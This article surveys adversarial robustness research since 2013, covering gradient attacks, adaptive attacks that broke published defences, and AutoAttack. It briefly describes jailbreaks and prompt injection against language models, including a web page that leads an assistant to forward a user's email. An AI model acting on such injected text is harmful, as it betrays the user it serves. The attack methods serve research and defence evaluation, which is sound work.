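# Adversarial robustness: a weakness of neural networks unsolved since 2013, and what it says about other AI gaps

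## The weakness found in 2013 and why forecasters cite it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning system to keep giving correct answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers study it mainly in neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition, game playing and chatbots. An ordinary test measures a network's accuracy on typical inputs, while a robustness test lets an attacker search for inputs that the network gets wrong. A network that scores 95% on the ordinary test can score 0% on the robustness test.

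Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the weakness in image-recognition networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Thirteen years of research have reduced it but not removed it. In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli wrote in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision". This matters to AI forecasters because many other weaknesses that experts once thought deep have disappeared within a few years, and this one has not.

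### What the 2013 experiments found

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels. An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel if the picture is in colour), and outputs a probability for every label. It computes these probabilities through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted average of its inputs and passes on a function of the result. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how a network that reads handwritten digits learns its weights. They start out random, and for each example image, training strengthens the connections that push towards the right digit and weakens those that push towards a wrong one.

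The loss measures how wrong the network is on one image. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and change the image to raise the loss.

Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a 2012 network for labelling photographs, labelled correctly, and searched for tiny changes that would make the network label them "ostrich". It labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich, though none looked any different to a person. The average distortion over 64 such images was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The illustration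 shows the differences between the original and altered pictures at ten times their real strength. The team chose the pictures at random, so these were not the best cases out of many.

The search worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. Some of the altered images also fooled networks the search had not targeted. Two of their networks for reading handwritten digits differed only in size, and each misread about 1.6% of new digits. The smaller network misread 20% of the digits altered to fool the larger one, and the larger misread about 7% of those altered to fool the smaller. Some altered images even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples, which is hard to explain if the weakness comes only from quirks of individual networks.

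Random noise about five times as strong as the adversarial changes made the same two networks misclassify only 4 to 5% of digits, compared with 100% for the adversarial changes. So the failures are hard to find by chance, but a deliberate search finds one close to every image. Ordinary testing samples typical inputs, so it would not have revealed them.

The phenomenon had precursors. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 talk by John Graham-Cumming on how to beat a spam filter that learns, and 2013 work by Battista Biggio and colleagues on evading trained models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that linear classifiers, the simplest kind, have the same problem, although people often read the results as a flaw of deep networks.

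### The terms, and the forms the weakness takes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Whether an attack counts as a fair test depends on the threat model, the stated limits on the attacker's changes, knowledge and resources. For images the main limit is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The usual budget for small colour images is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower every brightness value at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range.

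Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack on each one. Salvatore and colleagues give the ideal version formally. Take an image x with correct label c*, and let p(c | x) be the probability that the network assigns to label c. An attack succeeds if there is a change δ such that

- the most probable label for x + δ is not c*, and
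- no single value in δ is larger than the budget ε.

Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images for which no such δ exists. The attacker may leave an image unchanged (δ = 0), so any image the network already misclassifies counts as a failure, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can check every δ. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 brightness values, and at 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels even counting only whole steps, which gives up to 17^3,072 versions of one picture. Evaluators instead run a collection of strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly under all of them. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the model on images where the current ones fail.

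Image classifiers are the most studied case, but other systems have the same kind of failure. In a board game, the opponent cannot edit the program's input but can choose moves that lead to positions the program handles badly. This can work even against programs that beat strong human players in normal games. Language models face two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer used training or filters to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a web page might forward the user's email because the page contains an instruction to do so.

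These newer forms are harder to define and measure. An attacker on an image classifier may know the network's weights but may not alter them, and must keep changes to the image within a set budget. For language models, as Rando and colleagues explain, researchers almost always leave the input unlimited, since any text might bring out the forbidden behaviour, and some threat models let the attacker retrain the model too. Success is also harder to score, because an image label is right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which the same attack may fool. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted, which depends heavily on who is attacking and how hard they try.

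### The argument from closed gaps

Some people expect AI's remaining weaknesses to disappear largely because earlier ones have. Critics say an ability is out of reach for current methods, and a few years later a new system has it. Someone who has seen this happen several times may treat those gaps as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out, and conclude that hallucination (confident false statements) and unreliability on long tasks will disappear too.

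A good recent example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems on tasks they have not seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025, *ARC-AGI-2*) wanted tasks that ordinary people could do but machines could not, so they made puzzles that combine several interacting rules or steps that each depend on the last. They also tried to prevent solutions by brute-force search through possible programs, after finding that the 2020 entrants to an earlier competition, most of whom used that method, had together solved 49% of its hidden tasks. They tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved.

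As of 14 May 2025, the highest score by any AI system was 3.0%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its medium setting, was among the systems that reached it. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores under 5% as meaningful. On 9 July 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one row with its sister models Terra and Luna, at 92.5%. By November 2026 the top score in the same table was 95.8%. The low scores of 2025 therefore did not reflect a fundamental barrier, even though the test's designers had worked hard to make it resist shortcuts.

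The argument is an induction, though, so it depends on which cases are included. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* grants that deep learning researchers have proved sceptics wrong before but denies that this predicts the future. Without an example, that reply is weak, because a record of closed gaps is surely some evidence. It is stronger if it can point to a gap that people have tried hard and failed to close, and adversarial robustness is the obvious candidate.

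The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, airplanes and trucks. *RobustBench* (Croce and colleagues, 2021) keeps a public leaderboard of classifiers that defend against attacks on these pictures at a budget of 8/255. It scores every model with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack, because researchers testing their own defences had tended to overstate their robustness. It also invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

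As of 2 April 2026 the best model on the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Attackers can therefore make it misclassify about one in five of the pictures it otherwise gets right. An ordinary classifier with no defence has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Defences have improved, as the leaderboard lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for a well-known defence from 2018 and 65.87% for the best model from 2020. But the leading model dates from 2024, and no model had overtaken it by April 2026. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* observed in 2014 that no model had yet resisted such attacks while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs. That remains true on CIFAR-10, where the best undefended classifiers now get nearly everything right.

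Neglect does not seem to explain why the weakness persists. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the machine learning community had given robustness significant attention but made only modest progress. Rando and colleagues, who include some of the field's most experienced attackers, say that even these small-perturbation problems, which they call "toy" problems, remain largely unsolved. The same argument appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, under the title *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

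Still, the 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and the 73.71% on RobustBench are not directly comparable. The RobustBench entries come from research papers about small-image classifiers, while the ARC-AGI-2 scores come from the largest products of the richest AI companies. Part of the stall since 2024 may also reflect researchers leaving for language models, a shift that Rando and colleagues describe. In addition, nobody rewrites an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle after studying how a particular model fails, whereas robust accuracy counts a picture as a failure if the attack finds even one version, out of an enormous number, that the model gets wrong. A system could therefore improve a great deal on the first sort of test and very little on the second. That difference may explain the contrast, in which case the question about hallucination becomes which sort of test it resembles.

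### Three meanings of "solved"

People who disagree about whether robustness is solved, or ever will be, sometimes mean different things by "solved", which has at least three reasonable meanings.

Under the strictest meaning, **no failure can be found** because no input within the threat model makes the system fail. Testing alone can never establish this, because the robust accuracy it measures is only an upper bound. It takes a mathematical proof for each input, and so far models with such proofs have been much less accurate. One RobustBench entry from 2020 has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, too low to be useful as a classifier. For language models, the strict meaning is barely defined because there is no agreed limit on the inputs.

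A more forgiving standard is that **a network's failures are as rare as a person's**. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people some of the attacked pictures that fooled their model, which leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. They estimate that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because a change of 8/255 sometimes spoils a tiny picture so badly that it no longer matches its label. By that estimate, the best model is about 16 points below a person and 26 points below 100%. The human study was small, and it favored people in one respect, because the attack had searched for changes that fool the network rather than a person. Nobody knows how well a person would do against an attack with the same access to the person's brain. Salvatore and colleagues make a similar reservation when they say that networks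 are far less robust than human vision, "or at least" that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people.

The third meaning is that **failures are hard enough to find that the system can be used**. Locks, bank security and most commercial software work this way. Rando and colleagues record the view that layered, probabilistic defences of this kind may be all that security requires, though they are pessimistic about problems too vague to measure. Whether a system meets this standard depends on how much time, money and skill it takes to produce a failure, and on what the attacker gains from one. Robust accuracy is a poor measure of this. A jailbreak that takes an expert a month may be tolerable if it yields a rude poem and intolerable if it yields a working recipe for a pathogen. The standard also has to concern what attackers could do with a given effort, because a system that nobody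 has tried to attack is untested and may fail once someone has a reason to try.

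## How attacks are computed and why defences fail when re-tested

An attack on an image classifier uses backpropagation, the same algorithm that trains the classifier. During training, backpropagation calculates how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. An attacker uses it to calculate how much the loss would change if each brightness value in the picture rose slightly. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which for a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. A positive number means that raising that brightness value increases the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it does. Computing the whole list takes one pass forwards through the network and one pass back.

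The attacker needs the network's weights to do this. A white-box attacker has the weights and knows how any defence works. Most published defences are claimed to withstand white-box attackers.

### From one step to many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It changes the picture once:

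x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, ε is the perturbation budget, ∇L is the gradient, and "sign" turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1. The attacker therefore moves every brightness value by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. The sizes of the entries don't matter because the budget limits each value separately, so changing an unimportant value less would not allow a larger change elsewhere. On handwritten digits, with a budget of a quarter of the range from black to white, one of their networks misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read digits altered this much, since almost every pixel starts out either black or white.

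A linear classifier shows how such small changes add up. It multiplies each brightness value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. The attacker raises each value with a positive weight and lowers each value with a negative one. Every change adds 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031, to the score, for a total of 3,072 × 0.00031, or about 0.96. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only √3,072 × 0.00031, or about 0.017. The attacker's changes therefore move the score about 55 times as far as random ones, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

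If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, an attacker who lowers it by 0.96 cuts the classifier's estimate from 70% to 47%. Random changes of the same size typically move the estimate by no more than half a percentage point. The gap widens for bigger pictures, because the effect of a chosen perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of a random one grows with the square root of that number. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a chosen perturbation has about 388 times the effect of a random one.

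This also explains why training on random noise gives little protection against attacks. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a network on digits with added random noise as large as the changes the attacker was allowed to make. It still misread 86.2% of the attacked digits, barely fewer than without the noise training.

For a linear classifier, the single step is the best attack possible. A neural network's loss curves, however, so the gradient at the original picture is a reliable guide only close to that picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent the usual remedy. It takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

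x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L at x(t)) )

The symbol α is the size of a step, and Π is a projection that brings any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. On a CIFAR-10 picture the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within 8 brightness steps of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every brightness value by 2 steps in the direction that raises the loss.
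4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 steps from the original, and return to the second stage.

Mądry and colleagues repeated this step 7 times per picture when training their network and 20 times in their hardest test. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps and 45.8% under 20. The network was the same in every test, so using only the one-step attack would have overstated its robustness by 10 percentage points.

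"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether more searching would help by running its attack from 100,000 random starting points on a few pictures. The final losses were all close together, and the paper conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That was roughly right for the paper's own network, but many later defences broke the conditions the conjecture depends on.

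### Defences that the attack never really tested

In 2017 many teams had given up on classifying altered pictures correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten such detectors from seven papers. One was a second network trained to tell altered digits from ordinary ones. In the re-test it caught 98% of the digits altered by an attacker who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with eleven outputs, one for each digit and one for "altered", and ran a standard attack on it. The attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

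An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Adaptive attacks defeated all ten detectors. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He and colleagues attacked several combinations of weak defences and found that the combinations were not significantly stronger than their individual parts.

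Some defences resist attacks only because they hide the gradient that the attacks follow. Adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but the gradient does not point towards them. The published robust accuracy does not show whether an attack failed for this reason or because there were no adversarial examples to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, leaving out those with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine hid the gradient, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

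They traced the hidden gradients to three causes, and found a way round each one:

- Some defences put a step into the network that has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of on-off switches, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually flips no switch, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but used a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient backwards. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 50% to 0%.
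- Other defences make the network random, so that a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. One team resized each picture to a random size and padded its edges at random. They reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called a more thorough one "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced the figure to 0%.
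- A third group runs the picture through a long chain of calculations before classifying it, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous on the way back. PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating model to clean up each picture first, claimed 46%. Athalye and colleagues skipped the chain when computing the gradient and reduced this to 9%.

The two defences that kept their claimed accuracy were both forms of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures.

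Signs of hidden gradients often appear in a paper's own results. An attack with many steps should beat an attack with one, and an attacker who knows the weights should beat one who does not. Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Allowing larger changes to a picture should make the attack succeed more often, and allowing unlimited changes should make it succeed every time, because the attacker could turn every picture the same grey. When any of these expectations fails, the attack is probably stuck. The results for the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding contained such a warning. Its designers had reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% when they reused pictures altered to fool a different network, so the weaker attacker had done better.

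Researchers then began to claim that a defence was sound if it had none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide their gradients without displaying the usual signs.

By 2020 most defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues took thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them, although nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to theirs.

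One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradients. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture changes which outputs are kept and makes the loss jump unpredictably. Its designers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each picture, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far more than that, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had removed the protection it provides.

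Another of the thirteen was a detector that added noise to a picture and rejected it if the network's scores shifted suspiciously. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked picture until the network gave it the same scores as an ordinary picture of a different class, so its scores no longer looked unusual. After they also made the altered pictures stable under noise, the detector caught none.

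These re-tests do not measure how often defences fail in general. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of every re-test from 2017 to 2020 described so far, so the evidence relies heavily on a small group of very skilled attackers. The individual results are still hard to dispute, because an altered picture either fools the network or does not. Tramèr and colleagues offered their results to the designers of all thirteen defences. One team did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

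All of the attacks on the thirteen defences used known techniques, but the designers had not been persistent enough in attacking their own work. Persistence is difficult for them because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

### AutoAttack, the standard test

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested a broader sample of defences. They wanted a test that needed no tuning, so that nobody could tune it badly. Ordinary projected gradient descent was unsuitable because it uses a fixed step size, and the best size varies from network to network. It also usually relies on the training loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when the network is very confident.

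A designer can accidentally make a network's gradient useless to an attacker. Multiplying all of the network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the top label so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One 2019 defence had 79.67% accuracy against a gradient attack using the usual loss, and 41.16% against the same attack using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

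AutoAttack, the test Croce and Hein built, runs four attacks on each picture:

- The first is projected gradient descent with the usual loss and an automatic step size. The steps start at twice the budget and halve whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best picture found so far.
- A second run uses the scale-free loss. This compares the correct label's score with a rival's and divides the difference by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying every score by a constant has no effect.
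- FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradient at all, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the published one for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One model for reading digits fell from 64.25% to 0%. Accuracy also fell below the published figure in all nine further tests on defences with random components. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 points and ended at 44.04%. Several defences whose designers had claimed record robustness scored lower than that, including a CIFAR-10 model that fell from 68.7% to 36.45%.

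By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). But designers can, knowingly or not, tailor a defence to a fixed test. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

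### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

AutoAttack can still greatly overestimate a model's robustness, as a defence from August 2024 shows. Without adversarial training, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best existing models by 5 and 9 points.

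The eye makes small, constant movements and sees most of a scene blurred, so the brain receives many versions of the same object. Fort and Lakshminarayanan imitated this by feeding the network four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour.

They had also noticed that an attack that makes a network's final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the middle layers still classifying it as a dog. So they combined the predictions of several layers. With a plain average, an attacker could distort one layer's scores enough to outweigh the rest. They therefore designed a rule called CrossMax, inspired by auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. It first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. Then, for each class, it uses a middle-ranked score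 from among the layers instead of the highest.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had evidence for the defence besides AutoAttack. They ran an attack with no limit on how much it could change the image, starting from a blank image and aiming at a class such as "cat", and the result looked like a cat. Robust networks tend to produce recognisable images like this, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce something closer to noise. The result also suggested that the gradient was pointing in a sensible direction.

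Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested the defence in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with the published code and confirmed that AutoAttack gave high robustness figures, but two checks suggested that the figures were unreliable. A plot of the loss around a picture was full of spikes, which trap an attack that follows the gradient. They also modified a network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

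They then built a stronger attack in stages. The most important change was to compute the altered pictures on a copy of the network with a simple average in place of CrossMax, then show them to the real network. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws, and finally used more steps, more draws and a different loss. The table gives the share of 100 test pictures that the defended network still classified correctly.

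| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

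CrossMax had been hiding the gradient, and the random noise had made attacks harder still. The re-test used only 100 pictures, so each figure could be off by several points, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far larger than that. Zhang and colleagues tested the version that scored 62% under AutoAttack. They could not attack the larger or adversarially trained versions behind the 72% and 78% claims, because those models and their training code were not public. Nobody has shown how much of those claims would survive a re-test.

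The first version of the re-test contained an error. The attack ran in several stages and measured the budget for each stage from the end of the previous one, so the total change could grow to ten times the limit. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it and published new results, in which the attack still broke the defence. They now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program. The cat-like images turned out to be weak evidence of robustness, since a network can have gradients that make sense to people even if it has little robustness. Zhang and colleagues still think the multi-resolution idea is useful for other purposes, such as generating images.

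The re-test used only published techniques, and the attack that worked was available before the defence. AutoAttack's gradient-free component had not exposed the weakness either, although it was designed for such cases.

### Why language models make the problem harder

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, reported the same pattern for language models. Most of the recent defences it covered failed against attacks designed specifically to break them. Rando and colleagues argue that the field's difficulties will get worse with these models, because the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

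The problem is hard to define partly because a language model has no single task, so there is no agreed list of what counts as breaking it. A chatbot may comply when someone asks it to repeat a harmful sentence word for word. The output is technically harmful but reveals no real weakness, and no general rule separates such trivial cases from serious ones. Related problems in privacy are also hard to define. Researchers used to ask whether a particular picture was in a classifier's training set, which has a clear answer. The question is much less clear for a model trained on a large part of the internet, where near-copies of a passage may appear many times.

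Gradients are a much poorer guide for attacks on text than for attacks on images, because an attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255 but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. There is also no formula for "harmful" to use as the loss. Researchers can substitute a simpler goal, such as making the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, but the search is still hard and tends to produce gibberish. Programs find worse failures than people do in image models, but Rando and colleagues report that people still do better against language models, using role-play, long conversations and the kinds of persuasion that work on other people.

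Adversarial training and reliable testing both need a steady supply of strong attacks. If people have to invent the strongest attacks, a defender cannot generate millions of them. Defences for language models therefore tend to train on known attacks, add filters, or alter the input at random. None of these gives a precise guarantee, and some designers have already overestimated their defences.

The third difficulty is evaluation. Many of the language models used as judges count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is harmless. A defence that filters replies in much the same way as the judge will score almost perfectly, because it blocks the replies the judge would have counted. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so a fair test has to measure usefulness too, which depends on what each person wants from the model. Companies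 also change their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be testing the same system as the first.

The measured robust accuracy of an image classifier is an upper bound, so it can only be too high. A language model's attack success rate can be too low if the attackers were weak, or too high if the judge counted harmless replies as successful attacks. A change in that rate from one year to the next may reflect either problem, so both progress and failure could go unnoticed.

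The prediction that defences will not improve is less certain. Rando and colleagues reason that a field which cannot solve the narrow, well-defined problem has little hope of solving the vaguer one. That holds only if the narrow problem is easier, and they acknowledge the view that it isn't. An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a model that must not explain how to build a weapon only has to avoid one kind of output, whatever the context. The model can also refuse doubtful requests, though this turns away some legitimate users, while the standard CIFAR-10 test doesn't let a classifier decline to answer.

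They advise researchers to decide whether a paper is meant to expose harm or to advance scientific understanding. Showing that a widely used product can cause clear harm is worthwhile even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. Papers meant to advance understanding should instead study small, formal problems on which other people can check the result.

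## Explanations of why adversarial examples exist

Researchers do not agree on why small, deliberate changes to a picture fool neural networks, according to a 2026 review by Salvatore and colleagues. The disagreement matters for forecasting because, under some theories, the cause is a shortage of training data or parameters (the adjustable weights of a network), which developers can fix with money. Under others, the cause is what training rewards or the geometry of images, and spending more may help little. Several of the theories could be true at once.

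### Networks that behave too much like linear classifiers

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued in 2014 that neural networks fail for the same reason linear classifiers do, which is that thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. Engineers build neural networks largely from parts that behave linearly, because this makes them easier to train. The paper's main evidence was the success of the one-step attack, which treats the network as if it were linear.

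If this theory is right, larger pictures should make the problem worse, and averaging several networks should not cure it. A large enough network can approximate any function, so it could in principle resist attacks, but ordinary training does not reward resistance. The paper therefore describes training on digits altered by the attack, with 1,600 units in each layer instead of the original network's 240. The error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but attacks with several steps soon defeated networks trained this way.

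That defeat is hard to reconcile with the theory, because if networks were close to linear, one step would be nearly the best possible attack and more steps would add little. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also notes that linear classifiers do not always have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the boundary between two classes can tilt along directions in which real pictures hardly vary, so that it runs very close to the data. For example, if a corner pixel is almost always black, a classifier can give it a huge weight without making mistakes in training, and an attacker can then exploit that weight. High dimension probably makes attacks easier, but linearity alone does not explain them.

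### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they have learned real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any number computed from a picture, such as a measure of how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label, and robust if it still agrees after an attacker has changed the picture within the budget. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, even those that are not robust or that a person could not see.

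Their main experiment tested whether the changes that fool a network contain real information about the classes:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training picture, for example a dog, and pick another class at random, for example cat. Change the picture slightly until the network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the changed picture "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

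The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Since the labels had almost nothing to do with what a person could see, the new network must have learned from the tiny changes, and what it learned also helped it identify real cats. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same experiment gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

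A harsher version of the experiment gave every image of a class the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled "cat." A network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs "cats" and get nearly everything wrong. The network trained this way still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features instead. To rebuild each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with good robust accuracy, although the training included no attacks. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the pictures, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

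The theory also explains why an attack on one network often fools another, because both learn the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data. Of five network designs, those that learned best from the relabelled pictures were also the easiest to fool with changes computed for a different network.

The experiments do not show that every adversarial example arises this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that contain no useful patterns and do not transfer between networks. Gabriel Goh found that a little information from robust features leaked into the random version of the relabelled data, enough to explain a small part of the 63.3%. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, but point out that the fragile features alone keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

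More data and larger networks should therefore not help as long as the training goal stays the same, because they make a network better at finding every useful pattern, including the fragile ones. This prediction has held up well. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are highly accurate but still have no robust accuracy. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with text from a massive dataset, is also vulnerable.

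### The claimed trade-off between robustness and accuracy

If fragile features are useful, a network that gives them up should lose some accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this happens in an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. One input agrees with the class 95% of the time. Each of the d other inputs is the class multiplied by a small number η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

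Suppose there are 3,072 weak inputs and η is 0.054. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.108, about a tenth of the noise, can make each one favor the wrong class as strongly as it had favored the right one. The average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

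The theorem applies to every possible classifier for this task. If a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs is 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. Even unlimited data would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task itself.

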